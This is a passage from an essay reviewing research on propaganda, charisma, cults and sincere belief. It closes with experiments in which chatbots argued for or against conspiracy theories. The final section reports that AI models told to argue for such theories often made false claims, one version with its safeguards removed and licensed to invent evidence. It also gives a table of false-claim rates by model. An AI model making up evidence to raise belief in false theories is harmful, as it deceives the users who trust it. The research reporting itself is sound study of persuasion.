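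A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength, roughly the difference between a typical county and one with good reception, cut Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points. When Wang included Southern counties, the estimate fell to 1.4 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Roosevelt still won easily, with 57% of the vote in the average county outside the South.

Most of the votes Roosevelt lost did not go to Coughlin's candidate, Lemke. In a county with an average share of Catholics, the same increase in signal gave the Republican, Alf Landon, about 2 extra points and Lemke only 0.2, which could easily be chance. Lemke did gain in heavily Catholic counties. Coughlin therefore seems to have turned some listeners against Roosevelt without persuading most of them to follow him, although some may have admired Lemke but thought he couldn't win.

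We can roughly estimate the persuasion rate from a 1938 Gallup poll. About 30% of respondents outside the South said they had listened to Coughlin regularly before the election, and this share was about 12 points higher for each unit of signal strength. If that unit is comparable with the one in the voting results, Roosevelt lost 2.4 votes for every 12 extra listeners, or one vote for every five. Only about three in five listeners would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt, so Coughlin persuaded about a third of them. The true rate could be far from this, since the poll relied on people's memories from two years earlier and Wang could measure respondents' signal strength only by state.

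Coughlin later became openly anti-Semitic and sympathetic to fascism. Cities where his radio signal was stronger in 1939 were more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, in 1940. A one-unit increase in signal strength raised the chance by about 11 percentage points, when only 6% of cities had a branch. The same signal had no clear link with branches of the Bund's predecessor in 1934, which makes it less likely that Coughlin's stations happened to serve cities that already had Nazi sympathisers. A branch needs only a small group of enthusiasts, though, so these results are weak evidence of what most listeners believed.

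### German radio before and after the Nazi takeover

German radio provides a rarer kind of evidence because its bias shifted from against the Nazis to in their favour. Before 1929, stations mostly avoided politics. The government then introduced political news that favoured it, and denied airtime to the Nazis and Communists but not to other parties. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations, which gave the Nazis five weeks of pro-Nazi broadcasts before the March election.

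In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues estimated signal strength in each locality from the terrain and the transmitters' position and power. They compared how the vote changed in places with better and worse reception.

While the Weimar government controlled radio, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places that could receive it. Adena and colleagues estimate that the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 without radio, rather than 18.2%. The effect had reversed by March 1933, when the Nazis controlled the broadcasts. They won 43.9% in that election, compared with an estimated 41% or so without radio, which means radio accounted for about a quarter of their gain since November 1932.

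The reversal makes the study unusually convincing. Places with good radio reception differed from others in many ways, but it is hard to think of a lasting difference that would have hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in 1933.

Wang lists a persuasion rate of 36.8% for the German government's broadcasts in 1930, measured by votes against extremist parties. The rate for Nazi radio in March 1933 was 8.9%. The government had more than a year to influence listeners, while the Nazis had five weeks. The rates are also calculated as if the broadcasts affected only people who could hear them. If listeners repeated the news to neighbours without a radio, and those neighbours changed their votes too, the rate per listener is too high.

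Hitler's government also restricted the press, arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. These measures affected places with and without radio, so they shouldn't have produced the gap between them by themselves, but they may have made the broadcasts more persuasive by leaving fewer people to contradict them. We can't tell by how much, because the Nazis took control of the radio and silenced their rivals at the same time.

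One comparison suggests that silencing rivals does not make every kind of propaganda more effective. Caprettini and colleagues also studied a large Nazi march through Hamburg in February 1933, after Hitler had taken power, and found no significant effect on the vote. They think that by then people learned nothing new about the party from a march.

### Propaganda under the dictatorship

Elections after March 1933 were not a useful measure of opinion, so Adena and colleagues instead looked at anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and at deportations of Jews before 1942, which they say mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Both were more common in places with better radio reception.

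But the effect depended heavily on local history. It was strongest in places where people had carried out pogroms during the Black Death in 1348–50 or had voted for extreme nationalists in 1924. In places with a substantial Jewish community and no such history, radio reduced both letters and deportations.

Propaganda might change what people believe, or it might only signal to people who already hate their neighbours that they can now safely act on it. Adena and colleagues argue that a signal of safety should not make anyone less willing to denounce Jews, so the drop in denunciations in tolerant places suggests that broadcasts changed some people's views. This makes sense, but the drop is better evidence that propaganda put off listeners who already opposed it than that it converted neutral ones. A signal of safety could still explain most of the increase in anti-Semitic towns.

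Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth measured beliefs more directly in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015). They used 1996 and 2006 surveys of about 5,300 Germans, which included questions such as whether Jews had too much influence in the world. Germans who were children in the Nazi period had heard such claims for years at school, in the Hitler Youth, on the radio and in films, and few adults could safely contradict what they heard.

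More than 50 years after the Nazi regime fell, people who grew up under it were still more anti-Semitic than older or younger Germans. They were two to three times as likely as the overall population to give extreme answers to a series of questions. The increase was greatest among people born in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914.

This is some of the best evidence that persuasion can implant unsupported beliefs that last a lifetime. But even in this generation, only a small minority expressed extreme views, though others may have hidden theirs from the interviewer. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of schooling, because the same children had lived through the war and had parents who had lived under Hitler. The earlier voting patterns help separate indoctrination from the war, which affected districts of both kinds, but they show only where indoctrination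 worked best, not which part of it worked. A persuasion rate can't be calculated because nearly all German children of that age were exposed to the message.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 Hutu extremists led the killing of at least half a million people in Rwanda, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM encouraged the killing, called Tutsis "cockroaches" and sometimes broadcast the names of people to hunt down.

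In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott, like Wang, used differences in radio reception caused by hills. He compared Rwandan villages with better and worse reception, and measured participation in the genocide by the number of people prosecuted for it in local courts. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to the station. Militia violence also increased in villages near those with better reception, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

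The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the importance of RTLM in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He argued that its signal missed much of the countryside and that the timing of its broadcasts did not match that of most of the killing. Perpetrators he interviewed in prison rarely named the radio as their reason, and more often described pressure from officials or armed men who came to them in person. Their accounts are somewhat credible because blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse.

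In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), Gordon Danning objected to the later estimate on the grounds that people who could receive the signal did not necessarily listen, and that the result conflicts with interviews and other accounts of how the killing spread. The number of prosecutions is also an imperfect measure of participation, since it depends on who survived to testify and whom neighbours were willing to accuse.

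These objections show that the figure of 51,000 is less precise than it looks, but they don't rule out a real effect. If radio caused a tenth of participation, nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without it, and most of the people Straus interviewed would have been right to say that radio wasn't why they killed.

It is even harder to say whether RTLM changed anyone's beliefs. A listener might have joined the killing because he now thought his Tutsi neighbours were plotting to kill him. He might also have learned that the authorities supported the killing, that he could loot without punishment, or that refusing would be dangerous. Any of these would increase the number of prosecutions, so that number can't show whether beliefs changed.

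### Which conditions helped persuaders

The table gives the main result of each study. The persuasion rates for Hamburg and Coughlin are the rough calculations above.

| Case | Main estimate | Persuasion rate | Could opponents reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler's speeches, 1927–33 | About zero, except 1 to 2 points in one runoff | Unknown | Yes |
| Nazi marches, Hamburg, 1932 | 1 point more for the Nazis | About 1.4% | Yes |
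| Coughlin's broadcasts, 1936 | 2.4 points less for Roosevelt | About a third | Yes |
| Government radio, Germany, 1930 | 4.1 points less for the Nazis | 36.8% | Not on the radio |
| Nazi radio, March 1933 | 2.9 points more for the Nazis | 8.9% | Very little |
| Nazi upbringing, 1933–45 | Two to three times the usual share of extreme anti-Semites | Unknown | Hardly at all |
| RTLM, Rwanda, 1994 | About 10% of participation in the killing | Unknown | Very little |

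Persuasion rates depend so much on the method of calculation that differences between them are not very informative. Wang lists two studies of Fox News, an American television channel, that put its persuasion rate for the Republican vote around the 2000 presidential election at 11.6% and 58%. Since estimates for the same channel can differ by a factor of five, we can't conclude from these rates that Coughlin was a better persuader than Goebbels.

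Studies most consistently find that propaganda works best on people who already lean towards it. It was most effective in Nazi-leaning precincts in Hamburg, in historically anti-Semitic districts and among Coughlin's fellow Catholics. Hostile audiences sometimes turned further against the message. In another study on Wang's list, Croatians who could pick up nationalist radio from Serbia became more likely to vote for extreme Croatian nationalist parties, with a persuasion rate of 3 to 4%.

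The effect of silencing rivals is less clear. Coughlin took votes from a popular president who could answer him, so silencing rivals isn't necessary for moving votes. It may matter more for beliefs that opponents could easily discredit. Wang also found that people in states with a stronger Coughlin signal were less likely to follow news broadcasts or read a daily newspaper. His programme may have led some listeners to avoid rival sources without any censorship, but the poll can't show which came first.

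Longer exposure probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. Hitler's speeches lasted an evening and Nazi radio had five weeks before the vote, while Nazi schooling lasted up to twelve years and left traces half a century later. But the schools also taught children, and the dictatorship suppressed other teaching, so time alone can't explain their success. Among adults, a single march in Hamburg seems to have had an effect for almost a year, and three or more visits from Hitler did no more for the Nazi vote than one.

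## Experiments on charismatic speakers, and tests of whether followers believe what they profess

Hitler's crowds and Coughlin's listeners got the speaker's style and message together, so studies of them can't show how much the style mattered. In an experiment, one actor can deliver the same message with charisma to some people and without it to others. Experimenters can also test whether people believe what they say, which election results don't show.

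### One speech in two styles

Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021), in *Just Words?*, compared the two styles in a real workplace. A children's hospital in Birmingham, England, needed about 30,000 letters for a Christmas appeal, and an agency hired temporary workers to stuff the envelopes at home. The workers first came to the agency's office in groups of about eight, where they learned the task and heard a five-minute motivational speech from a professional actor. They didn't know they were in an experiment.

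The two versions of the speech had the same number of words and gave much the same information. The charismatic one used more metaphors, stories, contrasts and rhetorical questions, and the actor's gestures and expressions were livelier. Research assistants counted 44 uses of such verbal techniques in its 48 sentences, compared with 16 in the 41 sentences of the plain version. A third group heard the plain speech and earned an extra 12 pence for every envelope after the first 220.

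Workers who heard the plain speech returned an average of 231 envelopes. Those who heard the charismatic speech returned 271, which was 17% more and nearly as many as the 278 returned by workers with the bonus. The estimate is rough because the three groups had only 106 workers in total. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two speech groups about 4 times in 100, or nearly 6 in 100 if workers in the same session influenced one another.

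Antonakis and colleagues then looked for the same effect among students in Lausanne, who played a game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, each student received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so the group did best if everyone gave everything, but each student earned more by giving nothing. Before playing, the students watched a video of an actor urging them to contribute. The table shows their average contributions.

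| How students saw the speech | Students | Plain speech | Charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 436 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Alone, with contributions also raising money for a children's hospital | 300 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Together, with the same hospital donations | 228 | 13.6 | 16.1 |

Some of the 436 students in the first experiment saw no speech, and they gave 7.9 points. Charisma made a clear difference only when students watched together. Antonakis and colleagues cautiously suggest that charisma works better on an audience than on people who are alone, which is plausible, since preachers and cult leaders usually address groups. But a rough calculation from their results suggests that a gap this large between the second and third experiments would occur by chance about one time in six. In a further study, adding the same techniques to written messages had no effect.

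None of these experiments shows that charisma changed what anyone believed about the cause. Online viewers rated the actor more charismatic in the charismatic version of the hospital speech, but they didn't find the work any more meaningful. The workers also had good reason to think the letters would help sick children. The speech got them to work harder for a day on something they presumably already approved of.

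In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to play "Dr Myron L. Fox", a supposed authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He gave a charming lecture that was deliberately full of contradictions and invented words. Most of the 55 educators and mental-health professionals who saw it, live or on film, rated it favourably. In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the film to students, who also enjoyed it but, when asked directly, didn't think they had learned anything. Praise for a speaker is therefore weak evidence that the audience believed the speech.

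### Listening to a supposed healer

Some listeners respond to who they think a speaker is, regardless of the speaker's skill. In *The Power of Charisma*, Schjoedt and colleagues (2011) scanned the brains of roughly 20 Christians who believed in healing prayer, and a similar number of non-religious people, while they listened to recorded prayers. The researchers told participants that some speakers were non-Christians, some were ordinary Christians and some were Christians with healing powers, but ordinary Christians had read all the prayers.

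When the Christians thought they were hearing a healer, activity dropped in frontal parts of the brain that help people plan and monitor their actions. Those with the largest drops later rated the speaker as more charismatic and reported a stronger sense of God's presence. A 2026 review, *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, describes the effect as a suspension of critical evaluation similar to hypnosis.

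That interpretation goes further than the evidence. Activity in these regions can fall for many reasons, including relaxation, and the experiment didn't test whether listeners became more willing to accept a bad argument. The sample was also small, and the Christians already believed in healers. The experiment does show that a label can create charisma, since the "healers" had no special gift as speakers.

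The effect of a speaker's label depends on the audience. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes an international study that attributed profound-sounding statements to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People generally found statements credited to the scientist more profound, and the gap was widest among atheists. Religious participants tended to see meaning in both.

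### Campaigners, politicians and repeated claims

Political campaigns have given researchers far more chances to test persuasion by strangers. In a typical field experiment, a campaign randomly chooses which voters get a visit, a phone call or a leaflet, and researchers later ask both contacted and uncontacted voters how they will vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 such experiments and added nine new ones, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect on candidate choice was zero in both sets.

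Campaigns sometimes changed minds months before an election, but the effect wore off by election day, according to Mother Jones's summary of the research. One exception was Working America, a canvassing organisation that ran early experiments to find out which kinds of voter it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) reports that these voters remained persuadable until election day, and that in one state, concentrating on them gained the organisation 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting would have.

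A longer conversation with a stranger can also have a lasting influence. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to the homes of 501 voters in Miami. In ten-minute conversations, the canvassers asked some of the voters to recall a time when other people had judged them for being different. Three months later, those voters were still more accepting of transgender people than the others were. The experiment measured prejudice rather than belief in an unsupported claim.

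Politicians speaking to their own supporters have an easier task than canvassers. After the 2018 US midterm elections, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues showed real tweets to 4,283 Americans (*The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, 2021). One group saw four tweets in which prominent Republicans alleged fraud without evidence, another saw eight, and a third saw four followed by four fact-checks. A comparison group saw non-political tweets.

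Four tweets reduced confidence in elections by 0.15 standard deviations. On one question, about trust in elections, responses fell by about 0.16 on a 1-to-7 scale, equivalent to 2.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Eight tweets had little more effect overall, but they lowered Republicans' confidence by 0.27 standard deviations and had no clear effect on Democrats.

Berlinski and colleagues conclude that fact-checks did not measurably repair the damage to confidence in elections, though they may still have helped. Confidence fell by 0.09 standard deviations with fact-checks and 0.15 without them, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. Respondents answered straight after reading the tweets, so the study does not show how long the effect lasted.

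Supporters usually hear a claim like this many times, and repetition itself makes claims seem truer. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate plausible statements, some true and some false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of statements that weren't repeated didn't change. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

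In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found that seeing a false headline once made people more likely to believe it later, but repetition did not make them more likely to believe that the Earth is a perfect square. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr found that the effect faded with time. A single earlier exposure raised truth ratings by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale within minutes, but by only about 0.1 a month later.

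### Mercier's case against human gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks we should expect small effects like these. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues from evolution that if people believed whatever they heard, liars would exploit them, and anyone who stopped listening would do better. Human communication could therefore survive only if listeners could filter out most of what would harm them.

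According to Mercier, people evaluate a claim by comparing it with what they already believe, judging any arguments for it, and asking whether the source is competent and has a reason to deceive them. When these checks are inconclusive, people usually keep their old view. Exhausted or distracted listeners should therefore become more stubborn, the opposite of what the brainwashing thesis predicts. Mercier also argues that demagogues mostly succeed by telling audiences what they already want to hear, and that propaganda mostly fails when it contradicts them.

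Much of the evidence fits this. Nine out of ten guests turned down the Unification Church after attending its workshops, few prisoners in Korea adopted their captors' views, and Nazi marches seem to have backfired in hostile parts of Hamburg. Campaigners whom voters had no special reason to trust had almost no effect on them.

The main difficulty for Mercier is that a false claim can pass the checks when people trust the wrong source. Coughlin was a priest and a former ally of Roosevelt, so Catholic Democrats had reason to listen when he turned against the president. The recruiters at Boonville hid who they were and seemed to want nothing from their guests. In both cases, the listeners may have checked the source sensibly and still reached the wrong conclusion. Mercier accepts that people sometimes trust the wrong sources, but he considers this a less serious problem than their failure to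 trust reliable ones. That may be true of vaccines, but it does little to help someone who has just joined a cult.

Mercier's theory also has trouble explaining why repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim, since hearing the same source repeat itself adds no evidence. But the effect is small and seems to disappear for absurd claims, roughly where Mercier would expect people's plausibility checks to stop it.

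The theory also risks fitting any result, because its defenders can attribute failed persuasion to the listener's vigilance and successful persuasion to a claim that seemed plausible or a source that seemed trustworthy. A proper test would measure plausibility and trust before the message, then predict who would change their mind. The experiment with the fraud tweets comes close to this, since Berlinski and colleagues knew participants' party in advance, and the results were what Mercier would predict.

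Widely held false beliefs are a bigger challenge for Mercier. In a June 2021 Monmouth University poll, reported by the Milwaukee Independent, nearly a third of Americans said Joe Biden had won the presidency through fraud. That is tens of millions of people, and many of them had heard the claim from one politician and his allies. Mercier replies that false beliefs often spread because they suit what people already think or want, so the persuader deserves little of the credit. This explains the fraud claim fairly well, since people whose candidate has lost don't need much persuading that the winner cheated. He also replies that many people who hold such beliefs hardly act on them.

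### Beliefs at arm's length

Dorze people in Ethiopia once told the anthropologist Dan Sperber that leopards were Christians and kept the church's fasts on Wednesdays and Fridays, but they guarded their animals just as carefully on those days. Sperber's *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997) later distinguished two general kinds of belief. People use an intuitive belief, such as the belief that leopards eat goats, automatically when they think and act. They hold a reflective belief indirectly, for instance as something that the elders say and that must be true in some sense. They may defend it sincerely without working out what follows from it.

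Mercier uses this distinction to explain why false beliefs often have little effect on behaviour. In 2016, many Americans accepted a rumour that Democratic politicians were running a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. Nearly all of them did nothing, and a few left the restaurant bad reviews online. One man went there with a rifle to free the children he thought were held there. He was mistaken and dangerous, but he acted more like someone who believed the rumour than the reviewers did.

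The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen makes a similar argument about religion in *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023). He says that ordinary factual beliefs guide people in every setting, respond to evidence, and aren't a matter of choice. What he calls religious credence guides people mainly in religious settings, is partly a matter of choice, and helps define the group they belong to. In one study that fits this account, Rita Astuti and Paul Harris asked people in a Malagasy village whether a dead man could still see, think or remember. The villagers were more likely to say yes after a story about a ritual for the ancestors than after one about a corpse.

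Critics think Van Leeuwen distinguishes too sharply between religious and factual belief. Neil Levy, in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017), argues that ordinary beliefs also guide people in some settings but not others. For example, a man may know that his office has moved and still drive to the old one. Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne, in *Disbelief in Belief* (2016), point to religious parents who refuse medical treatment for a dying child, which parents would be unlikely to do if their belief were make-believe.

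Both sides can be right about different people and different doctrines. Someone can affirm for a lifetime that God is three persons in one without ever having to risk anything on it. A prophecy that the world will end on a certain Saturday is much harder to affirm without acting on it, because it obviously affects practical decisions, such as whether to keep paying the mortgage.

### Members playing a role

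In 1975 a middle-aged couple who called themselves Bo and Peep recruited almost 200 Americans with a promise that UFOs would carry them to heaven. Recruits gave up their jobs, families and possessions. Balch, a sociologist, joined the group under cover for seven weeks and later interviewed 36 people who had left. In *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult* (1980), Balch concludes that recruits first learned to act like converts, and that real conviction came later, if at all.

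Recruits could start acting like believers almost at once. Nine others arrived on the same day as Balch, and at first he couldn't tell them from established members because they already used the group's jargon. Yet very few recruits accepted the whole message when they joined. Most former members chose the spaceships when asked later which part had been hardest to believe.

Members were supposed to spend hours "tuning in" to beings at the next level of existence. Balch's assigned partner admitted in private that when she tried, "nothing ever happens", but at meetings she described messages from the beings as if they came all the time. The others were shocked when she left. Before one of the largest recruiting meetings, the two chosen speakers left to spend the day tuning in, but went to see a Robert Redford film instead. One of them, a former piano tuner who was considered especially good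 at tuning in, kept his tools in the car in case the prophecy failed.

Balch found that even long-standing members wavered between conviction and doubt. They kept their doubts to themselves because the guidelines discouraged open questioning. Hiding doubts in this way could make a group look much more convinced than it was, both to its own members and to outsiders. It also casts doubt on Lofland and Stark's method of asking core members which converts were sincere.

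The people Balch interviewed had all left, so they were probably more doubtful than those who stayed, and they may have remembered more doubt than they had felt at the time. What he saw himself during seven weeks in the camps is better evidence, though he saw only part of a scattered group. People who began by playing the role of believer could also come to believe. The group later took the name Heaven's Gate, and in 1997 Bo and 38 followers, some of whom had joined in the 1970s, killed themselves expecting to board a spacecraft.

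### Paying people to tell the truth

Researchers can't live under cover with every group of believers, but they can give people reasons to answer sincerely. Political scientists use the term expressive responding for survey answers that people give to support their side rather than to report what they think. *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, found a clear case of it. They showed people photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations and asked which photograph showed more people. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Donald Trump's voters chose the photograph of his inauguration, which showed the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) describes a replication that also found some partisans putting loyalty ahead of the facts.

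In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues paid people small sums for correct answers to questions on subjects such as unemployment and war casualties. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

The extra effect of paying for "don't know" suggests that many partisans had no firm belief, rather than knowing the truth and lying about it. Payment may also lead people to guess which answer the researchers consider correct. *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of such experiments, concludes that the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political questions is limited and ambiguous. It argues that partisans often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that hardly changes.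 If so, a voter who gives up one false claim when paid to answer correctly might adopt another and still vote the same way.

The most thorough tests concern the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tried several ways to identify people who endorsed the claim without believing it. They urged some respondents to answer honestly. They let others vent their feelings in a separate question, so that these respondents wouldn't need to use the fraud question for that. They also offered bets on predictions that stemmed from the claim.

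Another of their methods, the list experiment, lets people report a belief without the interviewer learning that they hold it. Half the respondents get a list of, for example, four statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list with the fraud claim added. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of people agree with the claim, although the researchers can't tell which ones. If far more people endorse the claim when asked directly, some of them probably don't believe it.

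Graham and Yair found that nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, but only about half were confident. The rest thought it plausible without being deeply convinced. Northwestern University's *New Study on Election Misinformation* describes a separate study in which researchers surveyed Americans eight times during and after the 2020 campaign. They invented falsehoods about both parties and asked people whether they had heard and believed them. If people were just cheering for their side, they should have endorsed far more of the stories about their opponents, but they believed stories about their own party at a similar rate.

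The political scientist Elizabeth Connors, who is more doubtful about what the polls mean, found that Republicans who sincerely believed the election was stolen pressured other Republicans to say so. Both findings could be true, because people who repeat a claim to please their friends may come to find it plausible, as some of Bo and Peep's recruits did.

Voting behaviour provides a rough check on whether Trump's supporters believed his claims of election fraud. PsyPost's *Trump’s election fraud allegations linked to temporary decline in voter turnout* reports on a study of Georgia's Senate runoffs soon after the 2020 election. Turnout among Trump supporters fell modestly, then recovered in later elections. Someone who truly thought the count was rigged might well stay at home, so the small drop is consistent with most supporters believing the claim without much confidence. It is also consistent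 with confident belief, since people can vote out of anger or habit.

### Five dollars now or five hundred after the end of the world

The best test of sincerity in a religious group involves a prediction by Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven and everyone else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed it that October, so money would soon be worthless to everyone. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) recognized in *The Economics of Faith* that this made it possible to measure belief in the prediction.

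In the two weeks before the date, the researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study and offered followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum four weeks later. Each person privately marked every amount, up to $500, that they would rather wait for. A coin toss decided whether the choice would count, and the researchers then drew one amount at random. Anyone who had marked that amount received a post-dated cheque for it, and anyone else received $5 at once. People therefore did best by marking exactly the amounts they preferred to an immediate $5.

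Of the 23 followers in the analysis, 22 would not wait even for $500, and the other wanted at least $200. The researchers also tested 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who expect Christ's return but reject attempts to date it. Half of them were willing to wait for $7 or less, so distrust of the researchers or trouble understanding the rules can't easily explain the followers' choices.

To see how strong the followers' belief must have been, suppose that a person would normally want $7 in four weeks instead of $5 now. If they think there is a probability p that the world will still be going, they should wait for any amount above $7/p. Refusing $500 then implies

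7/p > 500, so p < 0.014

If they cared only about the expected amount of money, they were more than 98% sure that Camping was right.

The followers may have refused to wait for reasons other than belief. Refusing had an expected cost of about $37 in the version of the experiment where the choice had a 50% chance of counting, and less than $5 in the version where the chance was 6%. A devout person might give up that much to avoid feeling disloyal to God, even with some private doubt. Van Leeuwen could add that the followers were still in a religious setting, since they had just come out of a Bible study and answered questions about their faith. But some of them reported making other sacrifices in anticipation of the date, which suggests that the belief guided them elsewhere too.

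The sample is a more serious limitation. About half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part, and listeners who doubted Camping's prediction were presumably less likely to attend a Bible study in the two weeks before the world was supposed to end. The experiment is strong evidence that some people sincerely hold an extreme unsupported belief, but it doesn't show how many of Camping's listeners did.

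### Whether sacrifice proves belief

Most evidence of sincerity is less clear than a choice between two cheques. People who see someone give up a career or a fortune for a cause naturally infer that the person believes in it. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* reports strong evidence that such displays help supernatural beliefs to spread. The inference is often right, because someone who was only pretending would still lose a great deal, but people also make sacrifices for reasons other than belief.

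Obedience can lead people to go along with someone who hasn't convinced them. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), a man in a lab coat told 40 volunteers to give another man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but most volunteers seemed to think they were real. Twenty-six went on to the highest level, many of them sweating or trembling. They found it horrible but continued because the man in the lab coat told them to, and their distress suggests that he hadn't convinced them the shocks were harmless.

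In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz drew on interviews with captured German soldiers to argue that most had kept fighting out of loyalty to their small unit rather than belief in Nazism. The historian Omer Bartov later objected, in *Hitler's Army* (1991), that casualties on the eastern front destroyed those units so fast that ideology must have mattered more. Either motive could lead a soldier to fight to the end, so that behavior alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

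Fear can also make people comply without believing. Jonestown had armed guards, some Xhosa men killed their cattle after threats from neighbours, and perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide described pressure from officials. Bo and Peep's recruits faced no such threats, but many had given away everything they owned before they reached the camp. One man of 58, who had left his wife and home, decided his fellow recruits were a bunch of flakes but stayed for a while because he had nothing to go back to.

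Sacrifices are therefore the most convincing evidence of belief when people make them in private, with no leader or comrade to please, and when the sacrifice would be foolish if the belief were false. Turning down $500 meets that standard fairly well, but moving into a commune with your friends doesn't, because their company may be worth it even if the prophet is wrong.

### How sincerity changes a conversion rate

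Correcting a conversion rate for sincerity can raise or lower it, since some people join without believing and others believe but never join. In Galanter's workshop study, 9 of the 104 guests (9%) joined, but roughly 21 others accepted the creed about as firmly and went home. If all 30 were converts, the rate was 29%. If only half of each group really believed, it was about 14%. Nobody knows how many of the 21 still believed a month later, away from the church's members, so a lasting rate could be well below any of these figures.

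Estimates of belief in the election-fraud claim mainly need correcting for confidence. If nearly a third of Americans endorsed the claim and half of those were confident, about 15% of the population firmly believed it and another 15% thought it might well be true. Some of the firm believers would have suspected fraud whatever Trump said, so even their share of the population isn't a conversion rate.

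Conviction also varies over time. Suppose 100 members of a group each believe its teachings half the time. A researcher who visits on one day will find about 50 believers, while one who asks whether they have ever believed will find 100. If a single week of doubt is enough to make a member leave, the group may lose most of them within a year, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they had never believed.

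## Experiments in which AI systems try to change beliefs

A chatbot can hold thousands of private conversations and argue either side of a question on request, so experiments with AI can control who hears what far more tightly than studies of workshops or radio can. Most of these experiments deal with ordinary political opinions, though, and only a few involve claims that the evidence doesn't support.

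### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The four experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues are the closest test of unsupported belief. Each of their 3,996 participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

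In the first experiment, people typically talked for about five minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had no safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, so on average the model was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them.

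Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Part of this gap probably arose because more participants started too high to rise by 40 points than started too low to fall by 40. The average starting rating was 55, and the spread of ratings suggests that about a third of participants started above 60 and about a tenth started below 40. Excluding the people who could not move far enough would change the shares to roughly 18% and 10%, so arguing for the truth may still have had some advantage in producing large changes.

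People who heard the chatbot argue for the theory also rated its arguments as stronger, and said it gave them more new information, than people who heard it argue against. Their trust in AI rose by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.4 in the other group. Yet about a quarter of the claims the chatbot made in support of the theories were false.

### Refusals, corrections and what people would share

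The later experiments used models with their normal safeguards. The table shows what happened when Costello and colleagues told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
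| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

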